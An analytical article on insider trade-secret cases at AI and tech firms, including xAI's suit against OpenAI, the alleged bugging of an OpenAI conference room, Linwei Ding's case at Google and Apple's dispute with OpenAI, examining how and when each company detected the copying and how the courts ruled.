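AirDrop sends files directly between nearby Apple devices. The files don't pass through the company's network, so a tool that monitors only network traffic can't detect them, though software on the laptop might. xAI apparently didn't find this transfer in the log review of 11 August, 11 days after it happened. It isn't clear from OpenAI's summary how xAI eventually found it.

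The date of that discovery isn't public either, but xAI had made it by 24 September, when it filed the suit that names Fraiture. If the inquiry into Li led xAI to Fraiture, the discovery came no earlier than 11 August, which puts the detection lag between 11 and 55 days.

xAI alleges that Fraiture kept the code for at least a few weeks and was not forthcoming about what he had downloaded. It believes he deleted the code while on garden leave, a period in which an employer goes on paying a departing employee who no longer works. OpenAI makes much of this, because Fraiture didn't start there until 2 September and couldn't have used code he no longer had. The argument depends on the deletion having been complete, which xAI alleged only on information and belief.

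Press reports of the February ruling differ in how firmly they state the facts. Belanger's *Musk has no proof OpenAI stole xAI trade secrets, judge rules* (2026) reports that two employees admitted stealing confidential information. Both had downloaded source code, and one had also taken a recording of a company-wide meeting with Musk. *OpenAI defeats xAI's trade secrets lawsuit* presents the theft of the code as xAI's allegation, which is the safer reading.

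xAI pointed to eight former employees in all. According to *OpenAI defeats xAI's trade secrets lawsuit*, the ruling describes the allegations against the other six as follows:

- Two kept work chats on their devices after leaving.
- One refused to sign certifications about confidential information.
- One tried and failed to open xAI information about hiring and data centres after starting at OpenAI.
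- Two simply left xAI for OpenAI.

The failed attempt is the only one of these where a control clearly worked, since the person no longer had access. The chats are harder to judge. OpenAI says xAI had its staff use personal messaging apps on their own phones for work, and in some cases kept sending company information to former employees who had tried to leave the group chats. If that is right, a former employee could have confidential messages without copying anything, and xAI would have no record of where those messages were.

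The person who refused to sign was presumably a senior finance executive whom xAI doesn't name. xAI alleged that he took the "secret sauce" of its rapid data-centre construction to OpenAI, according to Courthouse News Service. OpenAI replied that the executive had used the phrase to describe xAI's data-centre team, and that xAI hadn't accused him of downloading or keeping anything. OpenAI also says he left xAI after three months because he objected to conduct there that he considered unlawful, and had no contact with OpenAI until several weeks later. In October xAI added an allegation that he had taken a confidential expansion plan with him, according to Beck Reed Riden.

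### What the exit certificate could and couldn't do

On his last day, Li signed a Termination Certificate declaring that he had complied with his confidentiality agreement, made "a diligent search" for company documents and returned them all. The documents it listed ranged from notes and drawings to code and databases. If he had used a personal computer, server or email account for company information, he had to give xAI a copy of that information and then delete his own. He also agreed to give xAI access to his systems, on reasonable request, so that it could check.

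xAI says that all of this was false when he signed it, because he had copied the files a week earlier, still had them and never meant to give them up. It also says that it believed him. Because of the certificate, and because he was one of its first employees, it let him leave without further investigation and didn't treat him as a threat.

xAI had to say something like this, because a company that sues for fraud must show that it relied on the false statement. As a description of its security, it is less flattering. The record of the transfer was presumably already in xAI's logs on 1 August, and the company relied on a signature instead.

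The certificate couldn't have revealed the copying, because the signer could withhold the facts it required. A refusal to sign is visible, but it is weak evidence of copying, since someone in dispute with an employer may decline to sign anything. The finance executive refused, and in September xAI didn't accuse him of taking any files. Fraiture also had to sign a certificate, according to Beck Reed Riden, and it evidently didn't reveal the AirDrop transfer. Ding's affidavit didn't reveal his copying to Google either.

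The clause about access to personal systems could have exposed the copying if xAI had used it and Li had complied. xAI already had a similar right under the agreement he signed in February 2024, but it doesn't claim to have asked for access before 11 August.

A certificate may also remind an honest employee of forgotten files by asking them to search their personal devices. If the certificate is false, it gives the company more grounds to sue. Two of xAI's five claims against Li rest on the certificate he signed, but xAI could make those claims only after it read its logs, ten days after he signed.

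## What does the recording-device case at OpenAI add?

Google and xAI missed uploads that their own systems had logged. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, recorded speech with a hidden device and photographed confidential documents. Neither method requires sending a file through a company computer, so OpenAI may have had no comparable log to check.

Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October 2026, and OpenAI dismissed him that day. He had worked on the company's product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. He is charged with one count under the Wiretap Act, a federal law against secretly intercepting communications, and faces up to five years in prison. Prosecutors haven't charged him with trade-secret theft, and their account hasn't been tested at trial.

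The charge covers attempts, so prosecutors don't have to show that the recorder captured a conversation. That might have been hard in October. OpenAI had copied the device's memory card, but nobody could recover or decrypt any of the files, according to an FBI agent's affidavit described in *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026). OpenAI and the Justice Department have called the contents encrypted, but the agent wrote only that they may have been encrypted. A charge of trade-secret theft would require more, including proof that Alfozan meant a secret to benefit someone other than OpenAI.

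### From the room queries to the second recorder

Alfozan joined OpenAI in July 2025. Around mid-August 2026, according to the affidavit, he asked an internal AI assistant which meeting rooms held six or more people, which ones hosted important meetings and where external partners usually met. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device in San Francisco* (2026) reports that he also asked about building addresses and calendars. An engineer organising a meeting might ask any of these questions, but together they look worse because staff later found the recorder in a room that only executives and their assistants could book. OpenAI used the room for leadership meetings and for briefings with government officials and business partners.

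Fortune asked OpenAI whether the queries had alerted it before it found the device, and had received no answer when it published Gioino's article.

Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife for help building an audio recorder. Prosecutors attribute the prompts to Alfozan, whose own account shared identifiers and internet addresses with hers. They haven't charged his wife. OpenAI's security staff normally couldn't see an employee's private chatbot account, let alone a spouse's. It isn't known whether the chatbot was ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI would have held the conversation as the chatbot's provider, but not as Alfozan's employer.

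The room had no camera at the time, so OpenAI inferred that the recorder was installed on about 28 September. The recorder's software dates from that day, and cameras elsewhere in the office showed Alfozan near the room from 2:18 to 6:30 that afternoon. They also showed him near it on nine other days that month.

Staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. It isn't publicly clear why anyone looked there. A routine check would reflect well on OpenAI's security, but finding it while fixing a loose cable or a faulty screen would have been luck.

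OpenAI says it used its own models to understand the device and identify who had planted it (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices*, also reported that the company asked its models what the device was. On this account, the models helped only after staff had found the recorder. It is unclear how they helped identify Alfozan. They may have searched the logged room queries or sorted through camera footage, but this is a guess.

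By 5 October OpenAI was working with the FBI, and the room had a camera. At about 1:20 that afternoon, the camera filmed Alfozan checking behind the television. If staff had found the device five days earlier, this footage can't show him planting it, although some later reports say it does.

Alfozan also left a bag in a printer room that day. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder of the same kind, which they removed. He told the company he had lost the bag, collected it around noon the next day and then sent a list of items he said someone had stolen from it. The list included about $500 in cash, sunglasses and a power bank, but no recorder.

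### Why the detection lag is probably longer than two days

The detection lag at OpenAI was two days, counted from the device's installation to the discovery, compared with 17 days at xAI and 587 at Google. Judging by prosecutors' November filings, the full lag at OpenAI was probably longer.

Prosecutors now say investigators found dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that the recordings run up to September 2026. At least one involves representatives of a foreign government, and many involve discussions that may contain trade secrets. Investigators also found AI-made transcripts of some recordings, which Alfozan had allegedly sorted by date and content. Prosecutors say the evidence strongly suggests that he recorded many meetings he neither attended nor had authority to attend.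 *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported that they also allege he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files.

The recorder behind the television probably didn't capture most of this. It had been there for about two days, and in October nobody could read its memory card. The prompts about building a recorder began only on 24 September. If Alfozan did record dozens of meetings, he probably used something else for the earlier ones, and OpenAI didn't notice it at the time.

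The count should therefore start with the earliest recording or photograph, whichever came first. If that was a recording from 1 June 2026, for example, the lag would be 121 days. The lag can be at most about 15 months, because Alfozan had been at OpenAI for that long when staff found the device.

The end date of the detection lag is also uncertain. OpenAI learned of one recorder on 30 September, but it may not have known then about the other recordings or the photographs. If investigators found those only after the arrest, the lag for that material is at least nine days longer. Similarly, Google at one point knew about 66 of Linwei Ding's files but not about the earlier thousand.

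### Saudi Arabia and the dispute over bail

Officials treated the case as a counterintelligence matter from the start. In the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), FBI Director Kash Patel called protecting such technology one of the bureau's "highest counterintelligence priorities". Constantin reported a link to a presidential memorandum on superintelligence, but noted that the papers released by mid-October did not allege a motive or direction by a foreign government.

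The argument about Saudi Arabia has mostly been about whether Alfozan, a Saudi citizen, would flee. He had one-way tickets there for 12 October. His lawyers said he bought them more than two weeks before the alleged installation because the family planned to spend his paternity leave there. But the room queries allegedly date from mid-August, which makes the timing of the purchase less helpful to him. His wife and son left the day after his arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for, according to *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026).

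The defence answered that Alfozan had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview the following month. He offered almost all his assets, about $1 million, as security. On 19 October Magistrate Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody, after asking whether the Saudi government would repay him if he fled and lost the money.

In November the defence tried again, saying in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence to support the theory that Mr. Alfozan was stealing trade secrets", or that he was an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

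The admission is hard to reconcile with dozens of recorded meetings. We know of it mainly from the defence's motion, and prosecutors may have meant something narrower. Both statements could be true if investigators had the recordings but no evidence that Alfozan had shared them or planned to.

On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to pay $500,000, and three long-standing friends guaranteed the rest, according to AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reported that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The ruling was about bail, so it did not determine whether Alfozan made the recordings.

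The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gave the hearing date as 3 December. Prosecutors cited WhatsApp messages about AI projects between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family. In May 2026 the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", apparently meaning that he agreed. The exchange is some evidence that he might want to move to Saudi Arabia, but it doesn't show that he passed on a recording. His lawyer says he is complying with the terms of his release.

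### What file monitoring misses

When someone hides a recorder in a meeting room, the only file of the conversation is on that person's own device. If they carry the memory card out of the building, the company's data loss prevention software has nothing to inspect.

Audio used to be slow to exploit because someone had to listen to all of it. Forty one-hour meetings would take a working week to play back. Transcription software turns them into about 360,000 words of searchable text, or roughly two megabytes. Prosecutors describe transcripts sorted by date and content, which would let a reader go straight to the relevant meeting.

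OpenAI had other records, but they were weak signals on their own. Employees often ask about rooms, and an engineer near a conference room in his own office is not obviously suspicious. The footage became useful once staff had found a device and knew where and on which days to look. The rule about who could book the room did little to keep people out if the door was unlocked. Alfozan had no authority to enter, yet the camera filmed him checking behind the television on 5 October. OpenAI was already investigating by then and may have left the room open deliberately.

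Photographing a document on a work computer leaves a slightly better trace, because the computer can log that the employee opened the file. It can't log that the employee then photographed the screen with a phone, so if the employee was allowed to read the document, the log looks the same as it would for ordinary work.

Photographing documents is slow, which offers some protection for large collections. At ten seconds a page, the 2,425 pages of alleged trade secrets in Ding's case would take nearly seven hours to photograph, and an employee who opened that many pages in a day might stand out. The slowness offers little protection for a training method described on a single page, which would take ten seconds to photograph.

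Ordinary monitoring had a better chance of catching the alleged Dropbox uploads than any other step. If Alfozan made them from a work laptop or over the office network, OpenAI may have a record like those at Google and xAI. If he used his own phone and a mobile connection, OpenAI probably doesn't. It isn't clear which device or connection he allegedly used.

OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data. Constantin reported that statement on 14 October, more than a month before the filings about dozens of recorded meetings. The two are compatible because the statement doesn't cover research ideas, product plans or dealings with governments, which were often discussed in the room, according to the complaint. An insider could have recorded those discussions without accessing models or source code.

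## Do other cases at AI companies follow the same pattern?

As in the xAI case, most of the people accused in other cases had a new employer or start-up, and several allegedly copied files shortly before leaving. Only some of the cases involve a personal cloud account like the one Xuechen Li allegedly used. The company's first warning came from a different source in each of the five cases in the table: security software, messages on a colleague's laptop, a lawsuit, a supplier's email and a manager's suspicion.

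| Case | Material | Channel | First known copying | First alert | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samaneh Ghandali and two others (Google) | Hundreds of files, some on phone processors | A third-party communications platform | Before August 2023 | Google's security systems | Charged in February 2026 |
| Chang Liu (Apple) | Dozens of hardware files | Apple network storage that stayed open after he left | About 9 February 2026 | Messages on a colleague's work laptop | Trial set for July 2027 |
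| "Employee X" (OpenAI) | More than 100 files on an unreleased device | Personal accounts | By 2 June 2026 | A forensic search prompted by Apple's lawsuit | OpenAI countersued in November 2026 |
| Anthony Levandowski (Waymo) | About 14,000 design files | Work laptop, then a removable drive | December 2015 | A supplier's misdirected email, at least in part | Settlement, guilty plea to one count, pardon |
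| Xiaolang Zhang (Apple) | Car-project files and hardware | His wife's laptop, and by hand | April 2018 | A manager's suspicion when he resigned | Guilty plea, 120 days in prison |

The last two cases come from the self-driving car industry, where companies were fighting over departing AI engineers years before the race to build chatbots. They are the only two with guilty pleas. No trial has tested the allegations in the other three.

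### How Google caught one set of transfers and missed another

On 18 February 2026 a federal grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor and her husband Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Samaneh had been a hardware engineer at Google and Soroor an intern, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026). Khosravi had applied to Google several times without success and worked for another chip company. The alleged trade secrets include some about Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones. Tensor is a different product from the data-centre chips in Linwei Ding's files, despite the similar name.

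Prosecutors allege that Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google files to channels on a third-party communications platform, each named after one of the three defendants. Her sister allegedly sent many more. Copies later reached personal devices, as well as work devices at two other technology companies, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

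Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity without an outside tip, and the company revoked her access in August 2023. The announcement gives no date for the first transfer, so it doesn't show how long detection took.

At that moment, Ding's uploads had been in Google's logs for up to 15 months, and Google wouldn't find them for another four months. The form of the files is the most likely explanation for the difference. Prosecutors describe Ghandali sending complete documents, which probably kept the contextual details that Ding removed by copying and pasting. The destination may also have mattered. Ding used Google's own cloud service, which Google employees presumably connect to all day, whereas they have little reason to send internal chip documents to an outside chat channel. Both explanations are inferences, because prosecutors haven't said which signal Google's systems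 detected.

Google caught the transfers but didn't get the files back. Ghandali signed an affidavit saying that she had not shared Google's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Prosecutors say this was false, and that she and Khosravi then looked up how to delete messages and how long a phone company keeps them. The two allegedly kept opening Google's files on their personal devices, where Google couldn't see them. Four months after Ghandali signed her affidavit, Google accepted a similar one from Ding. It may not have known by then that hers was unreliable.

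The couple also allegedly spent months photographing hundreds of screens that showed information from Google and Khosravi's employer. The night before they flew to Iran in December 2023, Ghandali allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work computer. A device associated with her opened the pictures while they were in Iran. As in the OpenAI case, logs couldn't have recorded the photographing. The U.S. Attorney's Office treats the photographs as a way to avoid detection, and the timing is consistent with that, since the photographing began after Google had caught the file transfers.

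The indictment has 14 counts, covering conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction. The announced charges don't include economic espionage, although the files allegedly went to Iran. All three defendants are presumed innocent.

### Apple's former engineer and the storage that stayed open

On 10 July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees who now work there. OpenAI is developing consumer devices, and more than 400 people have moved there from Apple. The dispute is about hardware, not AI models, but it has led to a discovery at each company.

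The first case concerns Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left Apple for OpenAI on 22 January 2026 after eight years. In its complaint, Apple (2026) alleges that he kept a work laptop, ignored messages about returning his equipment and never had an exit interview. On about 9 February he found that he could still open Apple's network storage and wrote to Yu-Ting Peng, a colleague still at Apple, that this was "so funny". Apple says he then downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks, including a compilation of more than a thousand pages. Peng allegedly kept him up to date on Apple's projects until she joined OpenAI in April.

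Most of the alleged taking in the Apple case came after Liu resigned, when he no longer had any right to the files, whereas the copying in the xAI case came before the resignation. Apple normally closes a person's access to the storage when they leave, and it blames a rare bug for the failure to do so in this case. By its own account, Apple also knew that a departing engineer hadn't confirmed returning his equipment and wasn't answering, which would have been another warning sign.

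Apple found the bug while looking into internal messages, according to Ars Technica's *Apple sues OpenAI after ex-engineer allegedly used bug to steal trade secrets* (2026). The complaint says the messages were on a company laptop. Apple's server logs had also recorded activity in the storage, since the company later used them to check what other people affected by the bug had done. Evidently, the logs hadn't led anyone to question why a former employee was still downloading files.

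Apple doesn't say when it discovered the problem, but the lag can't exceed 151 days, the time from 9 February to the lawsuit. Apple says it cut off Liu's access as soon as it learned of the problem, so a lag of several weeks is more likely, unless he had stopped on his own.

In *Apple is getting this wrong*, a reply published on 3 August 2026, OpenAI said that Apple employees had asked Liu for help finding information after he left. It also said that leftover access was a common problem at Apple, so former employees could have access to files without wanting it or knowing about it.

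The messages OpenAI published with the reply support part of this. In late January a former colleague was copying Liu's notes for Apple's use, and in February and March Apple staff asked him technical questions. On 5 March he told them which team folder to look in. Someone else in that conversation called it "highly irregular" and asked to be taken off it. It isn't publicly known whether that person reported it.

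But the published messages include nothing between 31 January and 14 February, so they don't show anyone asking Liu to open the storage on about 9 February. They also don't explain why he would have downloaded dozens of files for himself. They do show that Liu and his old team were in routine contact, so such contact would have been a poor warning sign.

The two companies also disagree about whether OpenAI had a warning in February. Apple's complaint says it wrote to OpenAI with its concerns and never got an answer, while OpenAI says Apple's lawyer emailed the wrong person. The emails OpenAI published suggest that each account is partly right. The lawyer's first email, with a letter attached, apparently reached OpenAI's general counsel as intended on 23 February. A second email, meant for a different former Apple employee, went to the general counsel by mistake and thanked him for a phone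 call that had never happened. He then asked Apple's in-house lawyers whether the sender really represented them. The first email's subject line was about former employees keeping confidential information, so Apple was already investigating some of them by then, though it may not yet have found Liu's downloads.

Apple's inquiry then widened, much as xAI's had after it found Li's copying. Apple alleges that other departing employees emailed confidential material to their personal accounts, and that OpenAI interviewers asked candidates to bring real parts from Apple for "show and tell" sessions. A part carried out by hand leaves no record on a network, but one candidate allegedly took screenshots and downloaded files about a secret project in the hours before an interview, which left traces that Apple later found. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that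 by the time of a further filing, Apple had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information.

OpenAI says it has none of Apple's secrets and doesn't want any. In its counterclaims of 27 November, it also attacked the way Apple obtained its evidence. OpenAI argues that Apple encourages staff to keep work files in personal iCloud accounts and to do business over personal iMessage accounts, which mixes private messages with work, and that Apple had no authority to read some of the messages it relies on (Shultz, 2026, *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets*). Apple denies the counterclaims and says OpenAI is under an order to stop using Apple's confidential information (Inquisitr, 2026, *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*). Apple may be referring to an order that the two sides agreed in October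 to submit so that the court would not have to rule on Apple's request for an injunction. The trial is due to start on 19 July 2027 (Sellers, 2026, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle*).

### What OpenAI found when Apple sued it

The same lawsuit led OpenAI to discover a loss of its own. On 14 October 2026 it told the court that a former employee had sent more than a hundred confidential files to his personal accounts before going back to Apple after six months at OpenAI. The filing doesn't name him, but the later counterclaims call him Employee X. The files allegedly included detailed pictures of an unreleased device, engineering and manufacturing data, and supplier information.

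OpenAI says he sent some of the files just after midnight in Singapore on 2 June, his last day. It learned of this through "a recent and ongoing forensic investigation arising from this lawsuit", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026). OpenAI therefore found out after Apple sued on 10 July and no later than 9 October, when it raised the matter with Apple. That is between 38 and 129 days after 2 June. The lag would be slightly longer if he had sent other files earlier, and the counterclaims say he sent them over his last days at the company.

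If OpenAI searched his activity when he left, it evidently missed the files. The company may not have known that he was returning to Apple. Enough of a record survived for investigators to find the transfers months later, but OpenAI might never have looked without Apple's suit.

Apple began its own search on the afternoon OpenAI contacted it. Three days later it replied that it could not find any confidential OpenAI information and asked for details that would help it search again. Apple says OpenAI went to court instead of answering. A short search that finds nothing isn't strong evidence that the files never reached Apple, particularly if they were in personal accounts. OpenAI says it "understands" that the man gave Apple's senior leadership a presentation about OpenAI's product plans, but the public accounts don't give the basis for this.

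The dates also don't support OpenAI's newer suggestion that he may have joined the company to steal the documents. Sending files in his last days there would be weak evidence of his motives six months earlier. OpenAI's count of the files has changed too, from more than a hundred in October to "dozens" of documents containing highly confidential information and trade secrets in November. The two figures may count different things, like the totals in Ding's case.

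### The self-driving precedents

Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in February 2017 over files that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded in December 2015, when the project was still part of Google. Waymo said he took about 14,000 files, totaling 9.7 gigabytes, from a server that held hardware designs and copied them from his work laptop to a removable drive. The files included designs for lidar, the laser sensors that let a car measure its surroundings. Levandowski resigned about six weeks later and founded Otto, a self-driving truck company that Uber agreed to buy in August 2016.

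In December 2016, a supplier of lidar parts accidentally included Waymo in an email with a drawing of what appeared to be Uber's circuit board. Waymo's engineers thought the board looked strikingly like their own. The email arrived about a year after the download. The download had left records on Google's systems, and Waymo could reconstruct it in detail once the company had a reason to. Its size wouldn't necessarily have exposed it, since all of it would have fit within a limit of ten gigabytes a day.

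Uber settled in February 2018, during the trial, for shares worth about $245 million, so the jury never decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets. Prosecutors later charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to one count, which concerned an internal document tracking the project's progress. His plea covered much less than the 14,000 files for which the case is known. A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving the sentence.

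Apple became suspicious much sooner in the case of Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on its secret car project. Zhang resigned on 30 April 2018, just after returning from paternity leave, and told his supervisor that he was moving back to China and would work for XMotors, the American arm of a Chinese electric-car maker. The supervisor found him evasive and called in Apple's product security team, according to the FBI's criminal complaint.

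The team took back Zhang's work devices and reviewed his recent network activity, which had risen sharply in the days before the meeting, with bulk searches and downloads from confidential databases. Camera footage showed him on the campus on the evening of 28 April, while he was still on leave. Within days he admitted to Apple that he had taken circuit boards and a server and transferred files to his wife's laptop, which he handed over. Agents arrested him that July at San Jose airport as he was about to fly to China. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and was sentenced to 120 days in prison in 2024.

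Apple had an advantage because a manager acted on Zhang's resignation. The downloads alone hadn't led Apple to stop him, but the manager's unease prompted a review of his past activity within a week of the downloads. xAI allegedly had a similar record of Li's upload when he resigned in July 2025 but didn't find it for another two weeks. Zhang may have made Apple's task easier by naming a competitor as his next employer. Li had accepted a job at OpenAI before he resigned, but it isn't clear whether xAI knew.

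### What recurs and what does not

Scale AI's lawsuit against Mercor also alleges that an employee copied files to a personal cloud account before leaving for a new employer. Both companies supply human-labelled data that AI developers use in training. Scale sued in September 2025. It alleged that Eugene Ling, its former head of engagement management, had downloaded more than 100 customer strategy documents and other confidential files to a personal Google Drive while talking to Mercor, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). He allegedly met Mercor's chief executive while still at Scale. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Ling joined Mercor in August 2025 and that Scale says he shared the documents there. Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha said the company was investigating and had no interest in Scale's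 secrets, Claims Journal reported.

Tesla's 2019 suit against Guangzhi Cao is similar. Cao admitted uploading source code for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, to his personal iCloud account before he joined XMotors, but denied stealing it. He settled in 2021 and paid Tesla an undisclosed sum. Apple alleges that a former Vision Pro engineer moved thousands of files to personal cloud storage shortly before he left for Snap, according to MacRumors' *Apple Accuses Former Employee of Stealing Vision Pro Secrets* (2025).

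Personal cloud accounts appear in several cases, which isn't surprising because they are free, hold a lot of data, and can be opened from a new employer's office. The old employer can also find the connection in its logs, so companies are likely to discover these cases more often than those involving other channels. Levandowski used a removable drive, and X Corp. accuses a former engineer of copying six million lines of code to USB sticks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft* (2025). Chang Liu allegedly needed only storage that Apple had failed to close.

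The link with leaving a job may be overstated for a similar reason. Companies examine people who resign, and a competitor that hires them is worth suing. Someone who copies files and stays in the job for years gives the company less reason to investigate. Ding copied files for almost a year and stayed for months afterwards, and prosecutors say Alfozan was still working at OpenAI when he made his recordings. The Ghandali sisters moved to another chip company, but Google caught the older sister before she left.

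The cases differ much more in how the companies detected them. Google caught Samaneh Ghandali through software, and Apple caught Zhang because a manager was uneasy. In January 2019 Apple began investigating another car-project engineer, Jizhong Chen, after a colleague saw him taking photographs in a restricted workspace. All three were still employed at the time. Waymo and OpenAI found the copying only after the person had left, Waymo with help from a supplier's mistake and OpenAI with help from a competitor's lawsuit.

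## What have the courts done once the material was gone?

In 2026 a federal judge upheld Linwei Ding's convictions for stealing Google's trade secrets but threw out his convictions for economic espionage. Another judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI twice, the second time without letting xAI try again. In both cases, the accuser had the most trouble connecting the alleged copying to anyone beyond the employees accused of it: the Chinese government in Ding's case, and OpenAI in xAI's.

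### What prosecutors and companies have to prove

Ding faced criminal charges of trade-secret theft and economic espionage. xAI sued OpenAI under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), which lets the owner of a trade secret bring a civil claim in federal court.

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage | Civil claim under the DTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors | The secret's owner |
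| Standard of proof | Beyond reasonable doubt | Beyond reasonable doubt | More likely than not |
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone except the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for it | No requirement |
| Possible result | Up to 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine per count | Up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count | Damages, court orders and sometimes legal fees |

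A series of posts that includes Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* sets out what a theft conviction requires. The defendant must have improperly taken information they knew was proprietary, and that information must have been a trade secret related to a product or service in interstate or international commerce. The defendant must also have meant it to benefit someone other than the owner and known that the owner would be harmed. None of this requires anyone to have used the secret, so Ding could be guilty of theft even if, as his lawyers said, he never used the documents.

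In a civil case, the owner must show that it had a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it by improper means. Any one of those acts is enough, so an employee who copies files to a personal account may be liable even if nobody opens them again. A new employer is liable only if it did something wrong itself or the law holds it responsible for what its employee did.

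### How a company's security becomes evidence

All three claims depend on the "reasonable measures" test, so a company that goes to court must describe its own security, and the defendant can argue that it was inadequate. Ding's lawyers tried this unsuccessfully, telling the jury how many people could open the files.

xAI added more about its security when it amended its complaint against OpenAI in October 2025. It attached employees' confidentiality agreements and said that only a small group of engineers and executives could see Grok's code, according to Beck Reed Riden. It also said that employees needed a second login factor to reach cloud storage, and cited the exit certificates that Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture had signed.

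By xAI's own account, none of these precautions stopped Li from uploading the code. That doesn't defeat the claim, because the law requires only that the precautions be reasonable. Requiring them to work every time would exclude every stolen file from trade-secret protection.

The test favours precautions that a company can document. A signed agreement or a "confidential" label helps in court even if it would never have alerted anyone to a theft. The test may also make companies reluctant to explain publicly how someone got past their controls, since a later defendant could cite the explanation against them.

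It is less clear how a court would treat a company that collects logs but doesn't read them. The jury in Ding's case gave no reasons for its verdict, and the rulings in xAI's suit depended on what OpenAI had done, so neither case settled the question.

### Why Ding's espionage convictions fell

Ding no longer has any conviction for economic espionage, because Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all seven counts on 20 August 2026.

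Many pages still report the January verdict as if it stood. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* was accurate when it came out, the day after the verdict. But in October, two months after the acquittal, VOA (2026), a US government-funded broadcaster, still described Ding as convicted of economic espionage.

In April 2025, well before the trial, Chhabria indicated he was unlikely to dismiss the espionage charges. He also voiced a suspicion that Ding would not have faced prosecution had a country other than China been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

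A defendant must have the criminal intent at the time of the crime. The theft charges covered uploads that ended in April 2023, but most of the evidence about the Chinese government came from the last months of that year. Ding had stressed China's national AI policies in presentations to investors and had applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's municipal government, writing that he planned to help China acquire internationally competitive computing power.

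At a hearing after the trial, prosecutor Casey Boome tried to close this gap by arguing that a reasonable jury could find that Ding already had the plan in May 2022, when the uploads began. Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding intended in April 2023 from what he did that September or October, and called the government's position a "real stretch", Courthouse News reported.

Prosecutors also pointed to Ding's download of the files in December 2023. He was looking for government support by then, so the timing would have fit their case better. But Chhabria said they hadn't presented the download to the jury as a theft. Grant Fondo, one of Ding's lawyers, said prosecutors could have fixed this at trial with "a few sentences".

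Even a better presentation might not have been enough. Chhabria wrote in his ruling that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. By late 2023, Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors could answer that a government benefits when it buys computing power it needs, but Chhabria evidently required more than a hope of selling to the government.

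He also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Fondo had similarly told the jury in his closing argument that Ding "intended to do stuff that he never actually did" (Bloomberg Government). The description fits Ding's business better than his copying, which Google's security systems failed to detect for 19 months.

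The government can appeal an acquittal of this kind because a higher court could restore the jury's verdict without a second trial. The Next Web noted that the standard is demanding and that the Justice Department had not said in August whether it would appeal.

### A sentence of one day under a year

The acquittal cut Ding's maximum possible prison sentence from 175 years to 70, calculated from the limits for each count in Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Judges rarely impose sentences close to such totals. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months less a day, followed by two years of supervised release.

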